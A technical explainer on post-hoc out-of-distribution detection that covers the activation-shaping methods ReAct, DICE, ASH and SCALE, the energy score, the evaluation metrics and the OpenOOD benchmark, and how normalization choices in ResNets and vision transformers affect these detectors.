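# Activation-shaping out-of-distribution detectors and their reliance on batch-normalized convolutional networks

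## What does an activation-shaping detector read from a network?

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognizing inputs that belong to none of the classes a classifier was trained on. A classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in a thousand categories, assigns one of those categories to every image, even when none of them fits. This can have serious consequences, and *ReAct* (Sun, Guo and Li, 2021) gives the example of a self-driving car that meets an object missing from its training set. An OOD detector is added to decide whether to trust the classifier's prediction.

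Activation-shaping detectors change only the activations (the numbers entering a trained network's last layer) or the weights applied to them before computing a score. ReAct caps large activations, DICE removes weights that contribute little, ASH sets small activations to zero, and SCALE multiplies all activations by a factor computed from the input. Researchers developed these methods mainly on ResNets, which are convolutional networks (they pass small learned filters over an image). On vision transformers, which cut the image into patches and relate the patches to one another, several of the methods lose their advantage and some do worse than guessing, and the reason must lie in what the last layer receives.

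### From activations to a score

An input is in-distribution (ID) if it belongs to one of the classes the classifier was trained to recognize, and out-of-distribution (OOD) otherwise. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark for this field, gives the example of a classifier for CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes from airplane to truck. An apple or a mountain is OOD for this classifier, but a blurry dog is ID because dog is one of the ten classes. A detector gives each input x a score S(x) and labels the input ID if the score is above a threshold and OOD otherwise. Developers usually set the threshold so that 95% of ID inputs pass, which requires no OOD data. A post-hoc detector works on an already trained classifier without retraining it.

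The scores in question all come from the last step of the network. Everything before that step turns the image into a vector h of penultimate activations, with one number per unit (512 numbers in a ResNet-18). The last layer multiplies this vector by a weight matrix W and adds a bias vector b:

f = Wh + b

The entries of f are the logits, one raw score per class. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each logit and dividing by the sum of all the exponentials. The simplest detector uses the largest of these probabilities, the maximum softmax probability (MSP). *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) proposed it as a baseline. The MSP is useful for detection because it tends to be lower for OOD inputs, but it is a poor measure of confidence. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise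 to a classifier of handwritten digits, the average top probability was 91%.

Activation-shaping methods usually end in a different score, the energy score:

S(x) = log Σₖ exp(fₖ)

The energy score S(x) comes from *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020). They define energy with a minus sign, so that ID inputs have low energy, and then threshold the negative energy. This report uses the negative energy as the score, so a higher score means more in-distribution. The score is closely related to the MSP, whose logarithm equals the largest logit minus S(x). If every logit rises by 3, the MSP stays the same and the energy score rises by 3. The energy score therefore keeps the overall level of the logits, which the softmax discards. For one CIFAR-10 image and one OOD image of a house number, Liu and colleagues report softmax confidences of 1.0 and 0.99, but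 energy scores of 11.19 and 7.11.

A toy classifier with three classes and four penultimate units illustrates a drawback of that sensitivity to level. Let the weights from the four units be (2, 1, −1, 1) for cat, (−1, 1, 2, 0) for dog and (0, −1, 1, −1) for horse, with no bias.

| Input | Activations h | Logits (cat, dog, horse) | MSP | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ID image of a cat | 2, 1, 0, 0.5 | 5.5, −1, −1.5 | 0.998 | 5.50 |
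| OOD image, all units weak | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1.5, 1, −0.5 | 0.574 | 2.05 |
| OOD image, fourth unit large | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 5 | 6, 1, −5 | 0.993 | 6.01 |

In the second row, the score works as intended, and the OOD image scores far below the cat. In the third row, a single unit's activation has risen from 0.5 to 5, and the OOD image now scores higher than the real cat. The same unit lowered the horse logit by as much as it raised the cat logit, but the lower horse logit barely affects the score because the largest exponential dominates the sum. The energy score can never be smaller than the largest logit. In a network with a thousand classes, a unit with a very large activation will nearly always have a positive weight to some class, so a few such units can be enough to give an unfamiliar image a score typical of familiar ones.

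Sun and colleagues found this pattern in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet when they plotted the average activation of each penultimate unit. The averages were nearly constant across units for ID images but varied widely for OOD images, with sharp positive peaks at some units. Activation shaping modifies h before the score is computed, so it can alter those peaks.

### Measuring a detector

Almost all comparisons use two metrics. The first is AUROC, the area under the curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold changes. As Hendrycks and Gimpel note, it is also the probability that a random ID input scores above a random OOD input. A perfect detector reaches 100%, and random scores give 50%.

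An AUROC below 50% means that the ranking is inverted. In *Anti-coherence Regularized Absolute Scaling for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Kim, Yoon and Jin (2026) measured an average AUROC of 22.89% for ASH-S, the rescaling variant of ASH, on the vision transformer ViT-B/16. The OOD image therefore got the higher score in about 77 of 100 random pairs of one ID and one OOD image. The score still carries information about the input, since flipping its sign would raise the AUROC to 77.11%, but a user who has only ID data can't tell that it needs flipping.

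The second number, FPR95, is the share of OOD inputs accepted as ID when the threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs. Lower is better. Random scores give an FPR95 of 95%, so the 99.07% that Kim and colleagues report for the same ASH-S detector is again worse than chance. AUROC summarizes the whole ranking, whereas FPR95 measures performance at a single threshold, so one can improve while the other worsens. When Liu and colleagues replaced the MSP with the energy score on a CIFAR-10 network and tested it on texture images, FPR95 improved from 59.28% to 52.79%, but AUROC fell from 88.50% to 85.22%.

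FPR95 values may not be comparable across papers, because papers differ in which class they count as positive. Zhang and colleagues count OOD inputs as positive, so their FPR95, read literally, is the share of ID images that a detector rejects when it catches 95% of the OOD images. Kim and colleagues use the definition above, which fixes the threshold on ID images. Swapping the classes leaves AUROC unchanged but can change FPR95, sometimes by a lot if the two score distributions differ in shape.

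### The OpenOOD v1.5 test sets

Results also depend on which OOD images a paper uses. OpenOOD v1.5 standardizes this choice for ImageNet classifiers. Its ID test set is 45,000 images from the ImageNet validation set, and its OOD images come from five collections. Zhang and colleagues sort these collections into near-OOD (harder to detect) and far-OOD (easier). The last two columns of the table below show the AUROC that Kim and colleagues measured for the two basic scores on a ResNet-50.

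| Test set | Group | Content | MSP | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSB-Hard | Near | 49,000 images in 980 categories of ImageNet-21K, the larger collection around ImageNet | 72.16 | 72.35 |
| NINCO | Near | 5,879 images curated by hand | 79.98 | 79.70 |
| iNaturalist | Far | Fine-grained photographs from nature | 88.43 | 90.61 |
| Textures | Far | Surfaces and patterns | 80.47 | 86.74 |
| OpenImage-O | Far | Images selected from the Open Images collection | 84.99 | 89.15 |

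The energy score outperforms the MSP only on the far-OOD sets. The two perform equally on the near-OOD sets, where neither performs well.

For CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues separated near-OOD from far-OOD datasets by content. They classed other small pictures of objects as near, and digits, textures and scenery as far. They considered this division ambiguous for ImageNet because it has so many categories, so they grouped its OOD datasets by how well detectors performed on them. The "near-OOD" label on ImageNet therefore partly reflects where existing detectors performed poorly, and using it to explain why a detector fails would be circular.

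The OpenOOD protocol also sets aside 5,000 ImageNet images and 1,763 OpenImage-O images for tuning, so that nobody tunes on the test data. This matters for activation shaping because most of the methods need a percentile or a cutoff. Earlier papers chose their own tuning and test images. Sun and colleagues tuned ReAct on images of pure noise and tested it on iNaturalist, Textures and the scene collections SUN and Places365, which include neither of OpenOOD's near-OOD sets. Their plain energy baseline on a ResNet-50 averages 86.17% AUROC, while Kim and colleagues report 83.71% for the baseline on the five OpenOOD sets. A gap of two or three points between papers may therefore come from the test images alone.

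### Normalization with frozen or fresh statistics

Deep networks rescale their internal values at many points to keep training stable. They differ in where they get the mean and variance for this rescaling, and the source makes a considerable difference for OOD inputs.

Batch normalization (BatchNorm), which Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, introduced, treats each unit separately:

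y = γ · (x − E[x]) / √(Var[x] + ε) + β

Here x is the value of one unit, γ and β are a learned scale and shift, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. During training, the network computes the mean E[x] and variance Var[x] over the current mini-batch, the small group of images it processes together, and in a convolutional layer also over all positions in the image. At test time it uses fixed estimates from the training data, so BatchNorm multiplies each unit's value by one constant and adds another, whatever the input. The resulting values for an unfamiliar image therefore need not have zero mean or unit variance.

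Layer normalization (LayerNorm) takes its statistics from the input itself. For a vector with D entries:

μ = (1/D) Σⱼ xⱼ  σ² = (1/D) Σⱼ (xⱼ − μ)²  yⱼ = γⱼ · (xⱼ − μ) / √(σ² + ε) + βⱼ

*Layer Normalization* (2016) proposes normalizing each input with its own mean and variance instead of BatchNorm's statistics over training cases. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) points out that this works the same way at test time as in training, because it doesn't use batch statistics. OOD inputs are therefore also normalized with their own mean and variance.

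BatchNorm and LayerNorm can treat the same outlier very differently. If the input is (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 5) and every unit had a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5 in the training data, then before the learned scale and shift, BatchNorm returns (0, 0, 0, 9) and the outlier stays large. LayerNorm returns roughly (−0.58, −0.58, −0.58, 1.73) at the same stage. It would return the same vector if all four inputs were ten times larger, and no entry of its output can exceed √3 for four inputs, or √(D − 1) for D inputs. The outlier still stands out from its neighbours, but its absolute size is lost, and three positive numbers have become negative. Ioffe and Szegedy objected to using statistics from single examples for "discarding the absolute scale of activations". Their concern was what a network can represent, but the objection also applies to a detector that looks for unusually large activations.

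Group normalization (GroupNorm) uses the same calculation on parts of the vector. For a group S of units:

yᵢ = (xᵢ − μ_S) / √(σ_S² + ε), for each i in S

where μ_S and σ_S² are the mean and variance within the group. With a single group that holds every unit, GroupNorm becomes LayerNorm, as *The Hidden Power of Normalization Layers in Neural Networks* (2025) notes. In image networks a group is a block of channels (the output maps of a layer's filters), and *Group Normalization* (2018) computes the statistics over all image positions in that block, again for each input on its own. GroupNorm is not the default in any of the architectures compared below. It is still useful for diagnosis, since a ResNet can have GroupNorm in place of BatchNorm and keep everything else, including its activation function.

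### What reaches the final layer

Besides normalization, architectures differ in whether the penultimate activations, which are the input to the final layer, can be negative. In a ResNet, the last operation before pooling is a ReLU, the function max(0, x), which replaces negative values with zero. Global average pooling then averages each channel over all positions in the image, so the final layer receives only non-negative values. DenseNet, RegNet and MobileNetV2 share this property, but it is less common among newer models. Guglielmo and Masana (2026), in *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection*, list ten of the most accurate ImageNet models, of which only a RegNet-Y and a ResNet-152 guarantee non-negative penultimate activations.

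The two 2026 papers point to different causes for the negative values in the unrectified models. Guglielmo and Masana list the activation function GELU beside ConvNeXt and DeiT (a vision transformer). Kim and colleagues attribute the negative values in ViT and Swin, a transformer that works in local windows, to LayerNorm. The second explanation fits the architectures better, because GELU sits inside the blocks and its output never falls below about −0.17, whereas a LayerNorm sits near the end of the network and centres the values on zero. ViT applies this LayerNorm before passing on the vector of a single class token, an extra input element that collects information for classification. Swin applies it to each position before averaging, and ConvNeXt applies it after averaging.

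EfficientNet is an exception among the eight families. It is a batch-normalized convolutional network, but its penultimate activations can be slightly negative because its activation function is SiLU, x times the sigmoid of x, which falls to about −0.28 for moderately negative inputs. The other seven families have either frozen normalization statistics and non-negative activations, or per-input statistics and some negative activations. A poor result on ViT or Swin therefore cannot by itself show whether the normalization or the negative values are responsible. The table describes the standard ImageNet version of each family.

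| Network | Normalization | Activation function | Pooling | Can the final layer receive negative values? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | BatchNorm | ReLU | Global average | No |
| DenseNet | BatchNorm | ReLU | Global average | No |
| RegNet | BatchNorm | ReLU | Global average | No |
| MobileNetV2 | BatchNorm | ReLU6 (a ReLU capped at 6) | Global average | No |
| EfficientNet | BatchNorm | SiLU | Global average | Yes, down to about −0.28 |
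| ConvNeXt | LayerNorm, last applied after pooling | GELU inside the blocks, none at the end | Global average | Yes |
| Swin | LayerNorm, last applied before pooling | GELU inside the blocks, none at the end | Global average | Yes |
| ViT | LayerNorm, last applied before the class token is read | GELU inside the blocks, none at the end | None (class token) | Yes |

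## How do ReAct and DICE limit the influence of unusual activations?

In the toy classifier above, one unit with an activation of 5 gave an OOD image a higher energy score than a real cat image did. ReAct and DICE are both designed to prevent this. ReAct caps the activations before they reach the last layer. DICE instead removes many of the last layer's weights, so that a unit with little influence on ID images can no longer raise a logit.

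### ReAct's cap

Sun and colleagues replace each penultimate activation with the smaller of its own value and a constant c, and compute the logits from the result:

h̄ᵢ = min(hᵢ, c)  f = Wh̄ + b

ReAct caps every unit's activation at the same value c, which is a percentile of the activations on ID data. This is usually the 90th percentile, so 90% of ID activations pass unchanged. For the ResNet-50 in the ReAct paper, c = 1.00. ReAct then computes the energy score from the new logits as before. The rule resembles the ReLU6 in MobileNetV2, but ReAct's cap is lower and is applied only after training.

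Two vectors of ten units show what the cap does. Both sum to 10, but the OOD vector has most of its total in one unit.

| Input | Activations | Sum | After a cap at 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ID | 3, 2, 1.5, 1.5, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 10 | 2, 2, 1.5, 1.5, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 9 |
| OOD | 6, 2, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 10 | 2, 2, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 6 |

If a class had a weight of 1 from every unit and no bias, its logit would equal the sum of the activations. The two inputs would tie at 10 without the cap and score 9 and 6 with it. A cap at 6 would change nothing. A cap at 0.5 would reduce the sums to 3 and 2, and every active unit would output exactly 0.5, so the vector would show which units are active but not how strongly.

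### The original results and the choice of percentile

On the ImageNet ResNet-50, ReAct lowered the average FPR95 over the four original test sets from 58.41% to 31.43% and raised the average AUROC from 86.17% to 92.95%. Sun and colleagues chose the percentile from seven candidates by FPR95 on images of Gaussian noise and published the test results for all seven.

| Percentile p | Cap c | FPR95 | AUROC | ID accuracy |
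|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | ∞ | 58.41 | 86.17 | 75.08 |
| 99 | 2.25 | 44.57 | 90.45 | 75.12 |
| 95 | 1.50 | 35.39 | 92.39 | 74.76 |
| 90 | 1.00 | 31.43 | 92.95 | 73.75 |
| 85 | 0.84 | 34.08 | 92.05 | 72.91 |
| 80 | 0.72 | 41.51 | 89.54 | 71.93 |
| 65 | 0.50 | 74.62 | 74.14 | 67.14 |
| 10 | 0.06 | 74.70 | 57.55 | 1.22 |

Capping activations at the 99th percentile affects only 1% of ID activations but lowers FPR95 by almost 14 points. This is good evidence that a small number of very large activations cause much of the detector's error. Lowering the cap from the 80th to the 65th percentile makes detection much worse, leaving AUROC 12 points below that of the plain energy score. The cap falls only from 0.72 to 0.50, but 35% of ID activations are now at or above it. The accuracy column suggests that detection suffers because the cap removes differences between units that the classifier needs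 to tell its own classes apart. With the cap at the 10th percentile, the classifier can barely classify at all.

Once the detector has accepted an image, the classifier can make its prediction from the original activations, which avoids the loss of accuracy.

Sun and colleagues also varied the network, the score and the layer:

- On MobileNetV2, average FPR95 fell from 62.39% to 45.02%.
- With the MSP in place of the energy score, ReAct lowered FPR95 on the ResNet-50 from 66.95% to 58.28%, a much smaller gain.
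- On ResNet-18 classifiers, FPR95 fell from 71.93% to 59.61% for CIFAR-100 (small images in a hundred classes) but only from 35.60% to 32.91% for CIFAR-10.
- Of the four stages of residual blocks in the ResNet-50, only the last was a good place for the cap. Capping after the first stage gave an AUROC of 74.88%, and after the third 86.46%, about the same as no cap.

The layer result fits the usual view that early layers respond to edges and simple textures, which occur in both familiar and unfamiliar photographs. The peaks that ReAct removes appear in late layers.

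### Why a cap should remove more from OOD inputs

Sun and colleagues support the method with a small statistical model. On ID data, they treat each activation as a draw from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, with negative draws set to zero by the ReLU. This is a rectified Gaussian. The average amount that the cap removes from such a unit is

R_ID = σ · φ(a) − (c − μ) · (1 − Φ(a)), with a = (c − μ)/σ

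where φ is the standard bell curve and Φ(a) is the probability of a standard normal draw below a.

For OOD data, the model has two stages. Each unit i first receives its own typical level μᵢ, and the activation then varies around that level. The distribution of the levels is positively skewed, so most units have low levels and a few have very high ones. Averaged over units, the result is a lopsided bell curve. Its width is σ(1 + ε) to the left of the peak and σ(1 − ε) to the right, so a negative ε gives a long right tail. The average amount removed becomes

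R_OOD = (1 − ε)² · σ · φ(a′) − (1 − ε) · (c − μ) · (1 − Φ(a′)), with a′ = (c − μ)/((1 − ε)σ)

When ε = 0 and σ is the same, this formula reduces to the ID formula. With μ = 0.5, c = 1 and σ = 0.5, the cap removes an average of 0.042 from the symmetric curve and 0.137 from a curve with ε = −0.4, more than three times as much. Widening the symmetric curve to σ = 1 increases the reduction even more, to 0.198. OOD activations on the ResNet-50 are both more skewed and more spread out, and each difference should increase the reduction.

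The last step goes from activations to logits. Suppose each unit's activation falls by δ more for OOD inputs than for ID inputs. The logit of class k then falls by an extra δ · Σᵢ wᵢₖ for OOD inputs, where wᵢₖ is the weight from unit i to class k. This extra fall is positive only if the weights into class k have a positive sum. Sun and colleagues assume that they do, because adding a positive constant to every weight doesn't change the class probabilities.

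That justification works for the softmax but not for the energy score. Adding a constant α to every weight raises every logit, and therefore the energy score, by α times the sum of the activations. The assumption therefore changes the detector it is supposed to explain. The change probably improves the detector, since in the ten-unit example the added term would be 9α for the ID input and 6α for the OOD input. Sun and colleagues found that the shifted weights helped detection, and they note that their main experiments worked without the shift.

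A more basic limit is that the model takes the skew of OOD activations as given, based on plots of four OOD datasets. Sun and colleagues suspect that BatchNorm's frozen statistics cause this skew, a claim examined below. If the highest OOD activations were lower than the highest ID activations, the same formulas would imply that capping does harm. Guglielmo and Masana found that the highest activations were indeed lower on average for OOD images than for ID images in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. The derivation also compares only averages, so it can't show how much the two score distributions still overlap, which AUROC measures.

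### DICE's mask on the weights

A logit is a sum of products, each a weight times an activation. ReAct takes only the activations into account, while DICE (directed sparsification) also accounts for the weights. Sun (2023), in *Detecting and Learning Out-of-Distribution Data in the Open world*, presents DICE as the direct continuation of ReAct.

*DICE* (Sun and Li, 2022) starts from a plot of how much each penultimate unit contributed to the "airplane" logit in a network trained on CIFAR-10. Only a subset of the units contributed on airplane images. On OOD images, a sizeable share of the other units also contributed, by amounts that varied widely between images, and the logit was the sum of all these contributions.

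DICE first assigns each weight a contribution, averaged over the ID training data:

Vᵢₖ = E[wᵢₖ · hᵢ] = wᵢₖ · E[hᵢ]

The average runs over all training images and not only those of class k, so each unit has a single average activation, and the contribution is that average times the weight. DICE then ranks all the contributions in the matrix together, keeps the weights with the largest ones and sets the rest to zero. With M as the matrix of ones and zeros that records this choice, and ⊙ for entry-by-entry multiplication, the logits become

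f = (M ⊙ W)h + b

The sparsity p is the share of weights removed. A ResNet-50 for ImageNet has 2,048 penultimate units and 1,000 classes, so its last layer has about two million weights. For this network, Sun and Li use p = 0.7, which keeps roughly 614,000 of them. The mask is the same for every input.

The toy classifier from earlier shows how DICE differs from ReAct's cap. Suppose its four units have average ID activations of 1, 1, 1 and 0.2, so the fourth is barely active on ID images. The contributions are then (2, 1, −1, 0.2) for cat, (−1, 1, 2, 0) for dog and (0, −1, 1, −0.2) for horse. Keeping only the weights with the five largest contributions removes every negative weight and every weight attached to the fourth unit. The table gives the energy scores for the cat image and two OOD images, one with a peak activation of 5 at the fourth unit and the other with the same peak at the first.

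| Input | Activations | Plain energy | ReAct, c = 2 | DICE, five weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ID image of a cat | 2, 1, 0, 0.5 | 5.50 | 5.50 | 5.02 |
| OOD, peak at fourth unit | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 5 | 6.01 | 3.13 | 2.36 |
| OOD, peak at first unit | 5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 10.50 | 4.51 | 10.50 |

Both methods limit the effect of the peak at the fourth unit. Only ReAct limits the peak at the first, because that unit is important for cats and DICE therefore keeps its weight. It is reasonable to combine the methods, since DICE reduces the influence of units that show little activity on ID images, while ReAct's cap limits excessive activity in any unit.

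### The variance argument and what it leaves out

Sun and Li explain DICE by the variance of the logits on OOD data. Let v₁, …, vₘ be the contributions of the m units to one logit for a random OOD image, with variances σ₁², …, σₘ², and number the units from the lowest to the highest average contribution on ID data. If the contributions are independent, the variance of their sum is the sum of their variances. Removing the first t units therefore lowers the variance of the logit by

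σ₁² + σ₂² + … + σₜ²

Lower variance helps because the energy score is close to the largest logit. When a thousand logits are noisier, the largest tends to be higher, so noise can give an OOD image a high score even if it doesn't resemble any class.

Independence is a strong assumption for units of the same network. Without it, the reduction in variance also includes twice the covariance of every pair in which DICE removes at least one unit, and strongly negative covariances could cancel the benefit. Sun and Li report one check of this, on the CIFAR-10 network with images of house numbers as OOD data. Most covariances were close to zero, and the reduction with covariances included was still 4.6 (6.8 minus 2.2).

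The argument has a larger gap, which is that it applies equally to weights removed at random. If contributions are independent, deleting any of them lowers the variance. Sun and Li compared random removal with DICE on the ImageNet ResNet-50, removing 70% of the weights or units in each case.

| What is removed | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 58.41 | 86.17 |
| Random weights | 76.28 | 76.55 |
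| Random units | 83.91 | 64.98 |
| Weights of smallest magnitude | 52.81 | 87.08 |
| Units with the smallest weight norms | 90.80 | 49.15 |
| Weights with the lowest contributions (DICE) | 34.75 | 90.77 |

Removing weights at random makes detection much worse, so lower variance can't be the whole explanation. The remaining weights must also keep the ID scores high. Sun and Li give some evidence that the weights DICE keeps do this. For CIFAR-100, the average gap between the largest ID logit and the largest OOD logit was 6.67 with all weights, and between 7.28 and 8.04 at the tested sparsities, which ranged from 0.1 to 0.9.

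Magnitude pruning keeps large weights of either sign, whereas DICE removes large negative contributions first. Sun and Li attribute DICE's advantage over magnitude pruning to this difference, and their sparsity results on ImageNet support them. Removing only the lowest tenth of the contributions lowers FPR95 from 58.41% to 40.25%, about three quarters of the full gain. FPR95 stays between 34.58% and 34.75% from p = 0.3 to p = 0.7 and rises to 75.79% at p = 0.99. A ResNet's average activations can't be negative, so the lowest contributions all belong to negative weights. Most of DICE's benefit on this network therefore seems to come from removing negative contributions, and pruning weak positive weights seems to add little.

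This result is slightly odd because negative evidence should help reject an unfamiliar image. One possible reason is that the negative weights lower the logits of both ID and OOD images, but more erratically for OOD images.

### DICE's original results

Sun and Li tested DICE on the same ResNet-50 and four OOD test sets as ReAct, and also chose p using Gaussian noise. All rows except the last give FPR95.

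| Test set | Energy | ReAct | DICE | DICE with ReAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 55.72 | 20.38 | 25.63 | 18.64 |
| SUN | 59.26 | 24.20 | 35.15 | 25.45 |
| Places365 | 64.92 | 33.85 | 46.49 | 36.86 |
| Textures | 53.72 | 47.30 | 31.72 | 28.07 |
| Average FPR95 | 58.41 | 31.43 | 34.75 | 27.25 |
| Average AUROC | 86.17 | 92.95 | 90.77 | 93.40 |

DICE alone performs worse than ReAct on average and on every dataset except Textures, where it is far better. Combining the two gives the best average, but nearly all of the advantage over ReAct comes from Textures. Adding DICE makes ReAct slightly worse on SUN and Places365.

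On the CIFAR benchmarks, the order is reversed, with DICE ahead of ReAct. Sun and Li used a DenseNet-101 and six OOD datasets. For CIFAR-100, average FPR95 was 68.45% with the energy score, 62.27% with ReAct and 49.72% with DICE. For CIFAR-10, the corresponding figures were 26.55%, 26.45% and 20.83%, so ReAct barely changed the result. Even though both networks are batch-normalized and end in a ReLU, the better method depends on the network and the data.

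Like ReAct, DICE lowers accuracy somewhat, from 75.20% to 73.82% on ImageNet with the masked weights. The user can again avoid this loss by classifying accepted images with the original weights.

### The same methods under OpenOOD

The original gains shrink considerably on the OpenOOD test sets. Guglielmo and Masana report averages over all five sets for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They also draw on the benchmark's public leaderboard for this network, so some of these figures may come from there rather than from new runs.

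| Detector | AUROC, original sets | AUROC, OpenOOD | FPR95, original sets | FPR95, OpenOOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 86.17 | 84.03 | 58.41 | 50.46 |
| ReAct | 92.95 | 87.15 | 31.43 | 42.46 |
| DICE | 90.77 | 83.80 | 34.75 | 54.07 |

ReAct's advantage over the energy score falls from 6.8 to 3.1 AUROC points, and DICE goes from 4.6 points above the energy score to slightly below it. The two FPR95 columns may not be comparable, because OpenOOD counts OOD inputs as positive. This could explain why the energy score has a lower AUROC on OpenOOD but a better FPR95.

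The most obvious difference between the two sets of tests is the images. OpenOOD leaves out SUN and Places365 and adds OpenImage-O and the two near-OOD sets. The network or the image preparation also changed a little, since ID accuracy is 76.17% for Guglielmo and Masana and 75.08% in the ReAct paper. That change probably matters less, because on iNaturalist and Textures, which both sets of tests include, the energy score's AUROC in the ReAct paper is within one point of what Kim and colleagues measured.

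Tuning is also unlikely to be the cause. The original papers tuned on noise, whereas Guglielmo and Masana use held-out OOD images to choose the best setting for each competing method. If this difference has any effect, it should help DICE.

The near-OOD sets are the more likely cause. Guglielmo and Masana also report results for each dataset on a harder version of the benchmark, whose ID data include both ordinary images and images with altered appearance, such as corrupted ones. The numbers below are gains in AUROC over the energy score for ImageNet.

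| Test set | ReAct | DICE |
|---|---|---|
| SSB-Hard (near) | +2.41 | +1.08 |
| NINCO (near) | +4.23 | +0.01 |
| iNaturalist (far) | +13.92 | +8.51 |
| Textures (far) | +7.19 | +10.00 |
| OpenImage-O (far) | +7.12 | +4.20 |

Both methods help much more on far-OOD than on near-OOD images, and DICE has almost no effect on the near sets. This is probably because an image close to the training classes activates roughly the same units as a training image, at roughly the usual strength, so there is little for a cap or a mask to remove. The original four sets contained no near-OOD images. The averages in the table are also fragile, since DICE beats the energy score by 4.8 points in this version but loses by 0.2 in the standard version.

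### Which steps need non-negative activations

All the networks in these original tests pass only non-negative values to the last layer, and only part of the reasoning depends on this.

ReAct's rule is well defined for any activations, since a cap at a positive c leaves negative values unchanged. Its central formula also still holds, because the cap removes only the part of an activation above c, which is the same whether or not a ReLU has set negative values to zero. The rectified Gaussian is accurate for ResNets in being rectified, but the comparison between R_ID and R_OOD doesn't use this property and requires instead that OOD activations reach further above c than ID activations do.

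The guarantee that comes with the cap is different. If activations lie between 0 and c, no input can push the logit of class k above

bₖ + c · Σᵢ max(wᵢₖ, 0)

ReAct caps activations only from above, which is enough only when unusual activations cannot be large and negative. A unit at −5 with a weight of −1 adds 5 to the logit, just as a unit at 5 with a weight of 1 does, but ReAct with a cap below 5 reduces only the second contribution.

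DICE depends more heavily on the sign of the activations because it ranks weights by their average contributions. Its variance argument does not depend on sign, since variances add up in the same way for positive and negative contributions. When activations are non-negative, a positive weight never lowers its logit, so the sign of the average contribution gives the direction of any effect the weight has on an input. When activations have mixed signs, the average can mislead. For example, a unit might take the value 2 on half of the training images and −2 on the other half. It may separate two groups of classes perfectly, but its average activation is zero, so every one of its weights has an average contribution of zero and ranks below all positive contributions, however weak. After a ReLU, the same unit would average 1, and its positive weights would rank according to their size.

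## How do ASH and SCALE prune and rescale activations?

ASH (activation shaping) keeps an image's highest activations and sets all the others to zero, whereas ReAct lowers the highest activations and leaves the rest unchanged. *Extremely Simple Activation Shaping for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Djurisic, Bozanic and colleagues, 2022) introduced ASH and reported better results than ReAct on the same test images. *Scaling for Training Time and Post-hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection Enhancement* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) proposed SCALE, which prunes nothing and instead multiplies all of an image's activations by a factor that depends on how much of their total comes from the highest ones.

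### Three treatments of the surviving activations

All three versions of ASH begin with the same step. For each image, ASH finds the p-th percentile of that image's own penultimate activations and sets everything below it to zero. With p = 90 on a ResNet-50, about 205 of the 2,048 units survive. Let Q be the sum of all the activations before pruning, Q_p the sum of the survivors and n their number. The three versions treat the survivors differently:

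- ASH-P leaves them unchanged.
- ASH-B sets every survivor to the same value, Q/n.
- ASH-S multiplies every survivor by exp(r), where r = Q/Q_p.

The scaling ratio r is close to 1 when the surviving activations hold nearly all of the total, and it grows as their share shrinks. If all activations are non-negative, Q_p can't exceed Q, so r is at least 1 and the multiplier is at least 2.72. These lower bounds aren't guaranteed if some activations are negative. Doubling every activation leaves r unchanged because r depends on the relative sizes of the activations, not their overall level.

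ASH-B also multiplies the average surviving activation by r, although r does not appear explicitly in its formula. The average is Q_p/n before ASH-B replaces the surviving values and Q/n afterward.

SCALE applies the ASH-S multiplier to the whole vector:

h′ = exp(r) · h

The step-by-step versions in *Catalyst* (2026) show that ASH-S and SCALE compute the same two sums and differ only in whether they keep the small activations.

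The two ten-unit vectors from the discussion of ReAct, which both sum to 10, show how the treatments compare. If each method keeps the two largest units, those units sum to 5 for the ID vector and 8 for the OOD vector. The ratio r is 10/5 = 2 for ID and 10/8 = 1.25 for OOD, and the multipliers are 7.39 and 3.49. The table leaves out the zeros.

| Treatment | ID activations | Sum | OOD activations | Sum |
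|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3, 2, 1.5, 1.5, 1, 1 | 10 | 6, 2, 1, 1 | 10 |
| ASH-P | 3, 2 | 5 | 6, 2 | 8 |
| ASH-B | 5, 5 | 10 | 5, 5 | 10 |
| ASH-S | 22.2, 14.8 | 36.9 | 20.9, 7.0 | 27.9 |
| SCALE | 22.2, 14.8, 11.1, 11.1, 7.4, 7.4 | 73.9 | 20.9, 7.0, 3.5, 3.5 | 34.9 |

If a class has a weight of 1 from every unit, its logit for each vector is the sum of that vector's activations. Pruning alone gives the OOD vector the larger logit, because the ID vector loses half of its total and the OOD vector loses only a fifth. ASH-B always preserves the total, so the two logits stay equal. The exponential multiplier gives the ID vector the larger logit, and the margin is wider without pruning.

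### What ASH gained and what it cost

For ImageNet networks, Djurisic and colleagues applied all three versions after the last average pooling, where ReAct also caps activations. They used the original four test sets and the energy score.

| Detector | p | ResNet-50 FPR95 | ResNet-50 AUROC | MobileNetV2 FPR95 | MobileNetV2 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | – | 58.41 | 86.17 | 62.39 | 84.91 |
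| ReAct | – | 31.43 | 92.95 | 45.02 | 89.47 |
| DICE with ReAct | – | 27.25 | 93.40 | 31.64 | 92.68 |
| ASH-P | 60 | 50.32 | 89.04 | 57.15 | 87.34 |
| ASH-B | 65 | 22.73 | 95.06 | 35.66 | 92.13 |
| ASH-S | 90 | 22.80 | 95.12 | 38.67 | 90.95 |

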